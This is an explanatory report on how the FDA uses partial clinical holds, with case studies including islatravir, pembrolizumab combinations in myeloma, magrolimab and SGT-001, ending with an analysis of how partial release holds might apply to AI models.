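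The six-month limit was probably a practical cut-off rather than a measured threshold for cancer. Short trials in people could not have shown that longer treatment was safe. FDA's reviewer was not reassured by the absence of cancers among trial participants, because most known human carcinogens take more than ten years of exposure or delay to produce a tumour. Investigators therefore cannot guard against this kind of harm by raising the limit step by step and watching patients for signs of it.

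The rule applied to the whole class, so it also restricted drugs that had shown no problem. Naveglitazar, from the American companies Ligand and Eli Lilly, faced a delay of 18 to 24 months even though FDA had not reviewed any rodent data on it, according to BioWorld.

Muraglitazar's results were milder than those of many related drugs. Male rats developed bladder tumours at eight or more times the exposure in patients. Researchers traced these tumours to crystals in the urine, and making the urine more acidic prevented the crystals and the damage they caused. Other tumours appeared only at 50 or more times the exposure in patients. FDA's reviewer concluded that muraglitazar's cancer risk to people was probably negligible, but remained concerned about bladder tumours in the class as a whole.

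Limits that depend on long animal studies can last for years, because one study may take two years or more and FDA may then ask for another. In August 2018 the cholesterol drug gemcabene was still on partial hold while its developer, Gemphire Therapeutics, prepared a 13-week study in mice that lacked one of the PPARs. The company first had to breed enough of the mice (Osborne 2018, *PPAR for the course, hold to persist while Gemphire adds tox findings*).

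### How strong is the evidence for a cap?

In all four dose cases, FDA tied its concern to higher doses or the sponsor found a lower dose that FDA would accept. The evidence behind the decisions varied a good deal.

| Drug | What FDA stopped | Main reason | What it later allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorevunersen | Doses above 20 mg, then above higher ceilings | Too little animal evidence | 70 mg, then 45 mg, in phase 3 |
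| OAV101 | The high-dose group | Nerve inflammation in animals | One fixed dose, approved in 2025 |
| Islatravir | Trials of several forms, including the daily pill | Falling lymphocyte counts in patients | 0.25 mg a day, approved in 2026 |
| BNT326/YL202 | New enrolment in the US | Severe side effects in patients | A restart limited to lower doses |

Islatravir's final dose is probably the best supported, because hundreds of people have taken it and researchers measured the same blood cells whose counts had fallen before. The evidence for zorevunersen's original cap was the weakest, since FDA set it because data were missing, and the leg weakness that later appeared in monkeys may have little bearing on children. FDA was still entitled to impose the cap, because insufficient information is a ground for a hold. But such a cap mostly reflects how much the sponsor has tested, so it should be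 easier to raise than one that follows injuries to patients.

Animal studies can also make a dose look safer than it is. FDA had let Merck give people 0.75 mg of islatravir a day, and the fall in lymphocytes became apparent only in the trials. The first patients at each new dose are therefore an essential check, but early cohorts are small. If a side effect occurs in one patient in ten, there is about a 35 percent chance that no one in a cohort of ten will have it, and investigators may then raise the dose only because they were lucky. The BNT326/YL202 data came from 54 patients spread over seven dose levels, and data like these can show that the top doses are dangerous more convincingly than they can show that 3 mg/kg is safe.

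A dose cap also helps only if the harm is related to dose. A lower dose may do little to protect a patient who is allergic to the drug or receives a contaminated batch. In some trials FDA has limited the dose and later had to impose a full hold.

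## How does FDA stop some patients or study arms and let others continue?

A dose cap applies to every participant in a trial, but FDA can also stop a drug for only some of them when the danger depends on who takes it, how long they have taken it or what they take with it. FDA needs a difference between the groups, such as enrolment date or diagnosis, that changes the balance of risk and benefit and that trial site staff can check.

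### New patients and existing ones

In September 2026 Biohaven disclosed that FDA had placed a partial hold on opakalim, its experimental epilepsy drug. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug*, reported that FDA wanted more data on a metabolite (a substance the body makes from the drug) found in rodent studies. Biohaven had to pause recruitment to RISE-2, a late-stage trial, until it supplied the data. People already in the trial stayed on their assigned treatment, as patients had in the magrolimab leukaemia studies.

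The hold did not affect a second late-stage trial, RISE-3. According to World Pharmaceuticals, RISE-3 enrolled adults with focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain. Participants were having at least four seizures a month despite taking one to three medicines. After eight weeks of observation, they took 50 mg or 75 mg of opakalim, or a placebo, for another eight weeks.

Biohaven (2026) had announced on June 30 that RISE-3 was full. Even someone who entered the observation phase that day would have started treatment by about August 25, so a ban on new patients would not have affected RISE-3 by September 10, when the hold became public. A single rule that barred new patients but let existing ones continue would therefore have restricted RISE-2 and not RISE-3, so RISE-3's exemption is not evidence that FDA considered it safer.

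FDA can reasonably treat new recruits and existing patients differently. New recruits can stay on their current treatment and lose little by waiting a few months. If the hold covered existing patients, they would have to stop the drug, and suddenly stopping an epilepsy drug can bring on seizures. They could also lose any benefit the drug has given them. Biohaven reported that in an extension study of opakalim, seizures fell by at least half in 54 percent of participants taking 75 mg a day. That study was open-label, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

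Investigators also know more about existing patients. Someone who has taken a drug for three months has had blood tests and reported side effects, while nobody knows how a new recruit will react. And pausing recruitment limits how many people a hidden danger could harm. If a trial has enrolled 200 of a planned 400 people when a safety question comes up, the pause halves the number at risk, and the first 200 can still finish and provide useful data.

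This reasoning works badly for harm that builds up over time. If a metabolite slowly damaged an organ, the patients who had taken the drug longest would be in the most danger, but an enrolment-only hold would protect only new patients. FDA did the reverse with diabetes drugs that might cause cancer, letting new patients start but limiting treatment to six months. An enrolment-only hold therefore suits an open question better than a known, cumulative harm. FDA's request for more data suggests that the problem with opakalim was missing information.

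The regulation provides for enrolment-only holds mainly where safety is not the issue. The Code of Federal Regulations lists three situations in which FDA ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment, all in trials without a concurrent control group:

- The trial is interfering with a better-controlled one.
- There is not enough of the drug for both.
- Another drug for the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

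None of these implies that the drug is hurting the people who take it. When the concern is safety, patients come off the drug by default, and FDA has to make an exception to let them continue.

Even a narrow hold like this can matter commercially. Biohaven's shares fell by more than 10 percent on the news, and some analysts thought the company would need RISE-2 to win approval, according to Alvarado. Biohaven was still able to license the drug, closing a deal in December that gave the South Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals exclusive worldwide rights (Biohaven, 2026).

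### Time on the drug

FDA can also divide existing patients by how long they have been in a trial. It did this with three drugs for multiple sclerosis: tolebrutinib from the French company Sanofi, evobrutinib from the German company Merck KGaA (which is separate from the American Merck), and fenebrutinib from the Swiss company Roche. All three block Bruton's tyrosine kinase (BTK), an enzyme that helps activate some of the immune cells involved in the disease.

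FDA imposed partial holds on three drugs, tolebrutinib in June 2022, evobrutinib in April 2023 and fenebrutinib in late 2023, after a few patients in trials of each drug developed signs of liver injury, typically early in treatment. No new US patients could start the drugs. Patients already taking them had to stop if they were in roughly their first 60 days on tolebrutinib or their first 70 days on the other two. Patients past that point could continue.

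Taking only some patients off a drug can be better than taking everyone off it or stopping only enrolment. Suppose a drug injures the liver of 1 patient in 100 during the first 70 days and 1 in 1,000 during the next 70. A trial has 100 patients who have just started and 900 who have passed day 70. Taking the 100 off the drug would prevent one injury on average. Taking the 900 off as well would prevent about 0.9 more over the next 70 days, but 900 more people would lose their treatment.

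The early period may be riskier because susceptible people react quickly and drop out, or because the liver adapts. In either case, reaching day 70 with normal blood tests is evidence that a patient can tolerate the drug. There is no such evidence for a new patient, even one with the same age, diagnosis and dose.

The exact cut-off is less meaningful. A patient on day 69 faces almost the same risk as one on day 71, and there were too few liver injuries to show precisely when the danger ends. FDA's use of 60 days for one drug and 70 for the others is consistent with that imprecision. The hold also creates a problem for patients who must stop. Someone who comes off the drug on day 50 may have to go through the risky period again from the beginning if they restart, and their 50 safe days would be only partly reassuring.

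### Study arms and combinations

The clearest evidence for dividing a trial by arm comes from pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda. The drug helps immune cells attack cancer by blocking PD-1, a protein that restrains them. By 2017 FDA had approved it for six kinds of cancer, including melanoma and lung cancer. Merck was also testing it in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, together with the steroid dexamethasone and either lenalidomide or pomalidomide, two immunomodulatory drugs that are standard treatments for myeloma.

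Two phase 3 trials randomly assigned patients to the standard drugs with or without pembrolizumab. KEYNOTE-183 enrolled people who had already had at least two other treatments and gave them pomalidomide. KEYNOTE-185 used lenalidomide in newly diagnosed patients who could not have a transplant of their own stem cells. FDA (2017) published the results as they stood on June 2 of that year:

| | KEYNOTE-183 | KEYNOTE-185 |
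|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 249 | 301 |
| Median follow-up | 8.1 months | 6.6 months |
| Deaths with pembrolizumab | 29 | 19 |
| Deaths without it | 21 | 9 |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.85) | 2.06 (0.93 to 4.55) |
| Severe side effects, with and without | 83% and 65% | 72% and 50% |
| Tumour response, with and without | 34% and 40% | 64% and 62% |

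The hazard ratio compares the rates of death in the two arms, and a value of 1 means no difference. In KEYNOTE-185, patients on pembrolizumab died at about twice the rate of the control group. But both trials' confidence intervals include 1, so neither trial alone rules out chance by the usual standard. Pooling the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a hazard ratio of about 1.75 and an interval of 1.1 to 2.8, which excludes 1. This is a rough calculation, and the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. The monitors also looked at the data this early because they were already worried about deaths.

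Besides the deaths, two other findings supported a hold. Severe side effects were more common with pembrolizumab, and the response rates showed little sign of a benefit that might justify them. In KEYNOTE-185, the cancer may have taken longer to progress with pembrolizumab, but that estimate was very uncertain.

Merck (2017) announced on June 12 that it had accepted a recommendation from the trials' external data monitoring committee to pause new enrolment in both trials, and that existing patients would continue treatment. On July 3, FDA required everyone in the two trials to stop taking pembrolizumab. FDA had concluded that the risks of the combination outweighed any potential benefit in myeloma, which left little reason to make an exception for people already taking it.

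FDA placed a partial hold on only cohort 1 of a third trial, KEYNOTE-023 (Merck, 2017). The trial was testing pembrolizumab alongside several standard myeloma treatments. Patients in cohort 1 were receiving it with lenalidomide and dexamethasone, and they too had to stop pembrolizumab. Merck's other studies of the drug, in more than 30 types of tumour, were unaffected.

Merck called the holds on KEYNOTE-183 and KEYNOTE-185 "full", although other trials of pembrolizumab continued. Companies often use "full" to mean that all experimental treatment in one trial has stopped, whereas FDA's manuals apply the word to a whole IND.

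Randomisation made the two arms unusually easy to separate. Patients in both had the same disease and took the same background drugs, so pembrolizumab was the only systematic difference, and FDA could be fairly confident that removing it would remove the extra risk. But every patient in these trials had myeloma and took an immunomodulatory drug, so the results could not show whether pembrolizumab was dangerous only with those drugs, in myeloma generally, or in other blood cancers too.

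### The spread to other companies' trials

FDA responded by looking at trials of other drugs that block PD-1 or its partner protein, PD-L1. *Statement from Center for Drug Evaluation and Research Director Janet Woodcock* (Woodcock, 2017), dated August 31, said the agency was working with the drugs' sponsors and examining combinations with immunomodulatory drugs, as well as combinations with other classes of drug in blood cancers.

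A week later, Bristol-Myers Squibb (2017) announced partial holds on three myeloma trials of nivolumab, its own PD-1 drug. FDA had decided that the risks of adding PD-1 drugs to lenalidomide or pomalidomide outweighed the benefits in myeloma, and that the same was "possibly" true of using them alone or in other combinations. The company could not enrol new patients, but patients already enrolled who were benefiting could continue. Trials of nivolumab in other diseases went ahead.

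Celgene (2017), which was testing the PD-L1 drug durvalumab in blood cancers, announced the next day that FDA had put six of its trials on hold, five of them partially. Its list shows how FDA handled trials that resembled Merck's to different degrees:

| Trial | Disease | Given with durvalumab | What FDA stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-002 | Newly diagnosed myeloma | Lenalidomide | All durvalumab treatment |
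| MM-001 | Relapsed myeloma | Pomalidomide, or no immunomodulatory drug | New enrolment |
| MM-003 and MM-005 | Relapsed myeloma | Daratumumab, an antibody | New enrolment |
| DLBCL-001 | Untreated lymphoma | Chemotherapy and rituximab, with or without lenalidomide | New enrolment |
| NHL-001 | Lymphoma or chronic leukaemia | Several treatments | New enrolment in the arm with lenalidomide and rituximab |
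| MDS-001 and MDS-006 | Myelodysplastic syndromes; acute leukaemia in MDS-001 | Azacitidine, a chemotherapy drug | Nothing |

FDA made everyone stop treatment only in MM-002, which was very similar to KEYNOTE-185. It closed the two daratumumab trials to new patients although they involved no immunomodulatory drug, presumably because the participants had myeloma. NHL-001 studied a different disease, but one arm included lenalidomide, and FDA closed only that arm. The two trials that involved neither myeloma nor an immunomodulatory drug kept enrolling. FDA was less precise in DLBCL-001, where Celgene listed the whole trial as closed to new patients even though only some of them would have received lenalidomide.

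Celgene had not seen an imbalance of risk and benefit in its own data. FDA was relying on the similarity of Celgene's trials to Merck's, which is weaker evidence than deaths in the trial itself. This probably explains why FDA usually let existing patients stay. In the five partially held trials, patients could remain on treatment if their investigator judged that they were benefiting.

By September 20, FDA had told the investigators in such trials whether they had to stop permanently or only temporarily, while changes were made. Some of the restrictions were short. In December, according to Bristol-Myers Squibb's *U.S. Food And Drug Administration Lifts Partial Clinical Holds* (2017), FDA lifted two of the three holds on nivolumab trials after the company agreed to change the protocols. FDA later lifted the third, on the phase 3 trial CheckMate-602, after Bristol-Myers Squibb amended that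 protocol too. CheckMate-602 was testing nivolumab with pomalidomide and dexamethasone, a combination similar to the one in KEYNOTE-183, so FDA was willing to let at least one such combination be studied under an amended protocol.

A hold applies only to trials, and pembrolizumab was already on sale. US doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, so a doctor could have given a myeloma patient the same combination outside a trial. Woodcock warned doctors not to do this. She also told patients taking PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs for approved uses to continue, because FDA still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

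### One disease and another

A drug may be equally dangerous to two groups, but one has more reason to accept the danger. Pfizer's antibody tanezumab blocks nerve growth factor, a protein that makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive. It was a promising painkiller, but some osteoarthritis patients' joints deteriorated so badly that they needed replacement.

FDA put the osteoarthritis trials on hold in June 2010 and soon extended the hold to trials for other kinds of chronic pain, such as low back pain. By the end of the year it had also stopped trials of similar antibodies from other companies. It exempted trials for pain caused by cancer from all of these holds.

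There was no reason to think that cancer patients were less prone to joint damage, but their pain can be severe and hard to control even with opioids, and many have a short time to live, so they may reasonably accept some risk of needing a new hip. Osteoarthritis is rarely fatal, and patients may live with a damaged joint for decades. The statute lets FDA take this difference into account. The cancer patients were also easy to separate from the others, because a diagnosis is easy to check and they were already in their own trials.

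Still, dividing the trials by disease was crude. Researchers later linked the joint damage to higher doses of the antibodies and to long-term use of common anti-inflammatory painkillers alongside them. An FDA advisory committee supported further development in 2012, and when trials in osteoarthritis resumed, sponsors used lower doses and restricted those painkillers. In 2010, FDA had not known enough about the cause to set limits like these instead of stopping trials for whole diseases.

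### Holds that object to an exclusion

In the previous cases, FDA kept a drug from a group of patients. Under section 312.42(b)(1)(v), the last of the five general grounds for a hold, FDA can also impose a hold because a trial in a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children.

FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Amendment to Clinical Hold Regulations* (2000) explains that the agency was responding to the past practice of keeping women who could have children out of early trials. That practice protected potential pregnancies, but it denied women access to experimental drugs that might have saved their lives and left researchers with less information on how the drugs worked in women. The rule took effect on July 31, 2000.

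Suppose a company plans to test a drug for a deadly cancer and excludes all women under 50 because the drug caused birth defects in rats. FDA can hold the trial until the company admits them, because this is a blanket exclusion based only on reproductive risk. The company does not have to recruit any particular number of women, and it can still exclude those who are pregnant or who have an unrelated problem, such as a weak heart.

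The exceptions depend largely on what the excluded people would lose. Besides the exception for sponsors that open another trial to the excluded sex, a sponsor may exclude people who could have children from a trial in volunteers without the disease, because those people would not be giving up a possible treatment. There is also an exception for studies that make sense only in one sex, such as a study of how much of a drug passes into semen.

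A hold on this ground could hurt patients already in the trial. If the cancer trial had already begun, the men in it would by default have to stop taking the drug, even though it had become no more dangerous for them. FDA could let them continue, or raise the problem before the trial began. In practice, the rule probably influences sponsors mostly through the threat of a hold, because they can avoid one by rewriting the entry criteria.

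The rule restricts sponsors and does not expressly prevent FDA from ordering a partial hold that covers only women who could become pregnant. But for a deadly disease, such an order would create the exclusion that FDA adopted the rule to discourage. These women would be easy to distinguish from other patients, but a patient's ability to have children has little bearing on whether she should be allowed to risk an experimental drug when she is otherwise likely to die.

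## When does a partial hold fail to contain the risk, and what does it cost?

A partial hold leaves some people on a drug that FDA considers too dangerous, or too poorly understood, for others. Section 312.42 does not say when this is safe, but a partial hold can contain a risk only if four conditions are met:

- FDA and the sponsor know what the hazard is.
- The hazard lies entirely within the part of the testing that FDA has stopped.
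- The sponsor can keep the trial on the right side of the line.
- Monitoring would show soon enough if the line were in the wrong place.

Islatravir met all four conditions once Merck knew which blood cells to count and had found a dose that spared them. When FDA imposes a hold because information is missing, the first condition fails from the start. FDA then has to assume that a lower dose or shorter treatment is safer, and it relies more on monitoring. The third condition is usually the easiest to meet, and there is no sign that it failed with magrolimab or SGT-001. But in both cases FDA stopped part of the testing and later had to stop more.

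### Magrolimab

Magrolimab blocks CD47, a protein that cancer cells use to stop certain immune cells from swallowing them. Gilead was testing it with the chemotherapy drug azacitidine in acute myeloid leukaemia and in myelodysplastic syndromes (MDS), in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells.

On January 25, 2022, Gilead (2022) announced a partial hold on every study of that combination. Investigators had reported different numbers of unexpected serious reactions between study arms, although Gilead saw no clear pattern in them. The studies stopped enrolling new patients, while patients already enrolled stayed on treatment. In one study that tested several combinations, only the azacitidine cohorts stopped enrolling. Gilead listed its trials in lymphoma, myeloma and solid tumours as unaffected.

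FDA lifted the partial hold on the MDS and AML trials on April 11, after reviewing safety data from each trial. But Gilead's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on MDS and AML Magrolimab Studies* (2022) mentions a remaining partial hold on the lymphoma and myeloma trials. The original division between trials on hold and trials allowed to continue therefore lasted less than eleven weeks.

The three phase 3 trials then failed one after another. ENHANCE, in MDS, had finished enrolling in October 2022. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial Finds No Benefit for Magrolimab Combination in Higher-Risk MDS* reports that a first analysis found no improvement in remissions, and a second found that the trial was unlikely to show longer survival. Gilead stopped ENHANCE in July 2023 and described the safety data as consistent with what it already knew about the drug (Gilead, 2023). In August, FDA closed the US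 leukaemia trials, including ENHANCE-2 and ENHANCE-3, to new patients, as Endpoints News' *FDA puts partial hold on Gilead's CD47 hopeful in AML* reported. Gilead soon stopped ENHANCE-2 as well.

On February 7, 2024, Gilead (2024) announced that ENHANCE-3 had failed too, with an increased risk of death, mainly from infections and respiratory failure. FDA placed a full hold on all the leukaemia and MDS studies, and Gilead ended development in blood cancers. Eight days later, Gilead reported a partial hold on the solid tumour trials, which FDA had not restricted until then. Gilead abandoned the drug entirely at the end of April, according to Fierce Biotech's *New EHA data reveal how badly Gilead's $4.9B bet on CD47 imploded*.

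*Magrolimab Plus Azacitidine Versus Placebo Plus Azacitidine* (Sallman, Garcia-Manero and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of ENHANCE. *Magrolimab plus azacitidine vs physician's choice for untreated TP53-mutated acute myeloid leukemia* (Zeidner, Sallman and colleagues, 2025) reports those of ENHANCE-2, with separate results for patients who were too frail for intensive chemotherapy and those who were not. *The ENHANCE-3 study* (Daver, Vyas and colleagues) reports the final results of the third trial.

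| Trial | Patients | Median survival with magrolimab | Median survival without it | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENHANCE | 539 | 15.9 months | 18.6 months | 1.20 (0.95 to 1.53) |
| ENHANCE-2, frailer patients | 205 | 4.4 months | 6.6 months | 1.13 (0.78 to 1.64) |
| ENHANCE-2, fitter patients | 52 | 7.3 months | 11.1 months | 1.43 (0.64 to 3.24) |
| ENHANCE-3 | 378 | 10.7 months | 14.1 months | 1.18 (0.85 to 1.64) |

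Survival was shorter with magrolimab in every row, but each interval includes 1. Pooling the four results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a hazard ratio of about 1.19 and an interval of 1.01 to 1.41, which barely excludes 1. This calculation is rough because the trials covered different diseases and companion drugs. Fatal side effects were also more common with magrolimab in two trials, occurring in 15.2 percent of patients on the drug and 9.8 percent of the others in ENHANCE, and in 19.0 and 11.4 percent in ENHANCE-3.

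Monitoring was unlikely to expose this harm early. The patients were very ill and chemotherapy itself causes infections, so an investigator who saw one patient die of pneumonia could not tell whether magrolimab had contributed. Only a comparison between arms could show that it had, and that takes many patients. If the true rates of fatal side effects were those in ENHANCE, a trial with 150 patients in each arm would have about a 30 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a trial as large as ENHANCE, which had 539 patients, would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance.

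The partial hold of January 2022 was defensible given what FDA knew. The agency had seen an unexplained imbalance, and closing enrolment limited the number of people at risk while it looked for a cause. The decision to lift the hold is easier to question. ENHANCE-3 enrolled its first participant on July 7, 2022, according to the registry record copied by Syfrah (2021), so all 378 of its patients joined after FDA had reviewed the warning sign. If the two arms were equal in size, the difference in fatal side effects was about 14 people.

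FDA could have let ENHANCE continue and kept ENHANCE-3 on hold until the first results came in. That would have delayed the trial by about 15 months, a serious loss for leukaemia patients if the drug had worked, and FDA had no proof of harm to justify the delay. But it would have exposed fewer people to the drug while the main question was open.

### SGT-001

SGT-001 is a gene therapy from the American company Solid Biosciences for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which boys lack the protein dystrophin. A modified virus carries a gene for microdystrophin, a shortened version of the protein, into the patient's muscles.

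In November 2017 FDA let Solid Biosciences give its planned low dose but put the high dose on partial hold for manufacturing reasons. According to the company's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2018), a supplement to the documents for its share sale, Solid had to use fewer vials per patient and take each patient's dose from a single production lot. At about the same time, the gene therapy researcher James Wilson resigned from Solid's scientific advisory board, citing possible risks from high doses of this type of virus, as BioSpace's *Solid Biosciences Discloses DMD Trial Setback Amid $125M IPO Push* reported.

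The first patient, an adolescent who could no longer walk, received the low dose on February 14, 2018. Several days later he was in hospital with falling platelet and red cell counts and an activated complement system, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes and can also damage the body's own cells. He recovered with treatment, but Solid Biosciences (2018) announced on March 14 that FDA had put the whole trial on hold. In April the company reported that FDA had resolved the partial hold after accepting new data showing that the existing manufacturing process could support the high dose. The full hold remained, so the company could not give either dose.

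FDA had imposed the partial hold to address a different problem, and it did nothing to prevent this reaction. The hold was probably not a mistake. Wilson's warning concerned high doses, and starting with the lowest planned dose is the normal precaution. If FDA had stopped both doses until Solid answered the manufacturing questions, the first patient would probably have received the same low dose a few months later and faced the same danger.

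FDA lifted the full hold after Solid Biosciences added steroids, tests for complement activation and a drug that could treat it. All three patients in the low-dose cohort were doing well in late 2019. But early muscle biopsies had found little microdystrophin, according to the patient charity Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, so Solid quadrupled the dose. One patient then made 18 percent of the normal amount of protein, BioPharma Dive reported. The third patient on the higher dose had another complement reaction, this time with acute kidney injury and heart and lung problems, and FDA stopped the trial again (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Solid Biosciences Provides SGT-001 Program Update* (2019)).

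A limit on the dose per kilogram does not limit the total dose, which rises with the patient's weight. When Solid prepared to resume the high dose, 200 trillion copies of the virus's genetic material per kilogram, it required the first two patients to weigh no more than 18 kg (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2020). At that dose, a child of 18 kg gets 3.6 quadrillion copies, while an adolescent of 60 kg would get 12 quadrillion.

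### What a partial hold costs in evidence

Even a short interruption can damage a trial, because if patients miss doses, the results no longer measure the effect of continuous treatment. Sponsors may not know at first whether enrolled patients can continue. Goodwin's *Clinical Holds* (2020), a law firm's guide, advises them to ask during FDA's first call, because a later answer may come too late for the next dose. Closing enrolment does less damage, although patients who join after a long pause may differ from those who joined before it. The ENHANCE trial lost little in 2022 because it had already enrolled enough people for its first interim analysis.

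STRONG, the early trial of OAV101 in spinal muscular atrophy, lost much more. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that the low-dose cohort had 3 patients and the medium-dose cohort 25. The high-dose cohort was meant to have 24, but only 4 had enrolled when FDA imposed the partial hold, and the cohort never filled. The last patient completed the trial in May 2021, more than two months before FDA lifted the hold.

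With 24 patients, investigators have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in ten. With 4 patients, the chance is 34 percent.

The comparison between doses also suffers. Suppose the high dose improves a movement score by 0.8 standard deviations more than the medium dose, which is a large difference. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a difference that really exists:

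| Medium dose | High dose | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 patients | 24 patients | 80% |
| 15 patients | 14 patients | 58% |
| 25 patients | 4 patients | 32% |

The last two rows have the same total number of patients, so much of the loss of power comes from the imbalance between the groups. With only 4 people on the high dose, power would stay below 37 percent even if the open medium-dose cohort grew to thousands. STRONG enrolled its cohorts in sequence and did not randomise patients between them, so a real comparison would have been even weaker.

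A hold that permits only a low dose can also expose people to risk without much prospect of benefit, as the low microdystrophin levels with SGT-001 show. Patients on a daily pill may be able to move to a higher dose later. This is much harder with a gene therapy, because patients usually develop antibodies to the virus that delivers it, and these make a second treatment ineffective or dangerous.

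### Has anyone measured how often partial holds fail?

No published study appears to have measured how often people were harmed in the part of a trial that a partial hold left open, or how often FDA later had to widen the hold. The available figures mostly count holds, not their outcomes. According to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, FDA's drug centre had 259 full holds and 121 partial ones in fiscal year 2022, so about a third were partial.

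*Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* tracks outcomes and separates partial from complete suspensions. But only 5 of its 298 cases were partial, and the sponsors had suspended all the trials themselves. Four of the five partial suspensions happened because an international trial had filled its places before the Chinese sites enrolled anyone.

A useful study would need FDA's hold letters and safety reports from the part of each trial that continued. Company announcements are a poor substitute because they over-represent listed companies and dramatic events. The study would also have to separate failures of containment from other reasons for a wider hold. BioWorld reported that in August 2022 FDA moved a Foghorn Therapeutics blood cancer trial to a full hold after additional deaths that might be linked to its drug. That looks like a failure to contain the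 risk, whereas the full hold on SGT-001 was a response to a new problem. Simply comparing partial holds with full holds would mislead, because FDA presumably chooses partial holds when the danger already looks narrower.

### Too lenient or too cautious?

Some critics consider partial holds too lenient compared with full holds. Patients already taking magrolimab could stay on it for more than five months after FDA closed the leukaemia trials to new patients, although the ENHANCE trial had already failed and ENHANCE-2 soon did. Patients are usually allowed to continue because stopping could also hurt them, but that reason is weaker when large trials have found no benefit. FDA can narrow the exception for existing patients in such cases. In the solid tumour trials in 2024, only patients who were benefiting could continue, and they had to consent again.

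A partial hold may also let a trial finish and settle whether a drug is harmful. ENHANCE-3 did this for magrolimab, but some of its participants were harmed in the process. A trial needs a control group to settle the question. Without one, the extra deaths from infection in ENHANCE-3 could easily have been mistaken for the normal course of leukaemia.

Those who find FDA too cautious compare partial holds with no hold at all, and can point to a rising number of holds. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* review that counted an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, and 747 in 2022 by mid-December. The review linked the trend partly to the risks of gene therapy. But Pink Sheet found that holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to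 70 in 2022, while holds in the drug centre rose from 234 to 380. Neither set of figures shows how many holds were unnecessary, and FDA would also impose more holds if it received more applications.

STRONG is better evidence of excessive caution, but waiting for longer animal studies was still reasonable, even though the trial lost most of its high-dose cohort as a result. The sponsor searched its patients' records for signs of the nerve damage seen in animals and found none, and the longer studies showed that the damage did not get worse. FDA knew neither fact when it imposed the hold, and doctors cannot undo the treatment.

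Sometimes a partial hold is the less cautious option. In July 2014 FDA put a trial of TKM-Ebola, an experimental Ebola drug, on hold because healthy volunteers had developed raised levels of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation. In August, during the West African epidemic, FDA changed this to a partial hold, which made it possible to treat infected patients with the drug. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* praises the change for avoiding an all-or-nothing choice. A risk that was too high for a healthy volunteer could be worth taking for an infected patient, who could easily die without treatment.

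## What could a partial hold on an AI release restrict, and when would it beat a full one?

A sponsor can keep a trial within a partial hold because it supplies the drug and records how much each participant takes. An AI developer has similar control over some models but not others, depending on how it releases them.

### How AI models reach users

Most people use AI models through a chat product on a website or app. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases, the model runs on servers the developer controls. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download this open-weight model and run it without the developer's help.

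Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that a hosted model gives people a tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer can screen requests, ban users who break the rules and withdraw a function that proves dangerous. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its limits and pass copies to others.

Shevlane also doubted that developers could solve this by publishing only some of the information. Microsoft researchers tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not use the chatbot at all or found substitute code online and could use it fully.

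Other forms of release fall between these. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that only the developer can use to models published with their training data and code. One level is staged release, which OpenAI used for its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between stages. This resembles a dose-finding trial, except that OpenAI could not take back a size it had already published.

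A release hold is a government order or request that delays or suspends the release of a model. A partial release hold covers only some capabilities, users or regions. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger a release and that export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models.

With an open-weight model, a government has to act before publication. Even a plan to publish the weights later is risky, because they can leak before then. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

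### Matching the drug lines to AI

Most of the lines that FDA uses to divide testing have a rough counterpart in AI:

| Limit on a drug | Possible limit on a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Number of requests, use of tools, length of unsupervised work | One answer may be enough to do harm |
| Study arm | Capability | A capability has no sharp edge |
| Patients | Access tier | Most of the harm falls on people other than the user |
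| Protocol | One product or application | Users may be able to do the same task in another product |
| New enrolment | New customers | Existing customers may also misuse the model |
| Site | Region | Users can disguise their location |

Governments are likely to care most about restricting a model's capabilities, but these are among the hardest limits to define. A drug's dose is a number that can be set to zero, whereas "cyberattack capability" covers many tasks, some of which are also part of ordinary programming. A company trying to repair its software and a criminal trying to break into it may both ask a model to find the same flaw.

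Investigators can also leave a drug out of one study arm completely, but an AI developer usually has to leave a capability in the model and try to stop people from using it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those in a restricted area. A hold on a capability therefore mostly restricts requests that look as if they need it.

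An access tier is a group of users who get a particular version of a model or set of its functions. FDA separates patients because a drug affects them differently or because some have more to gain from it. A government would separate AI users mainly by their intentions and how well they guard their accounts, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. The people at risk from an AI release are also mostly members of the public who, unlike trial participants, did not volunteer.

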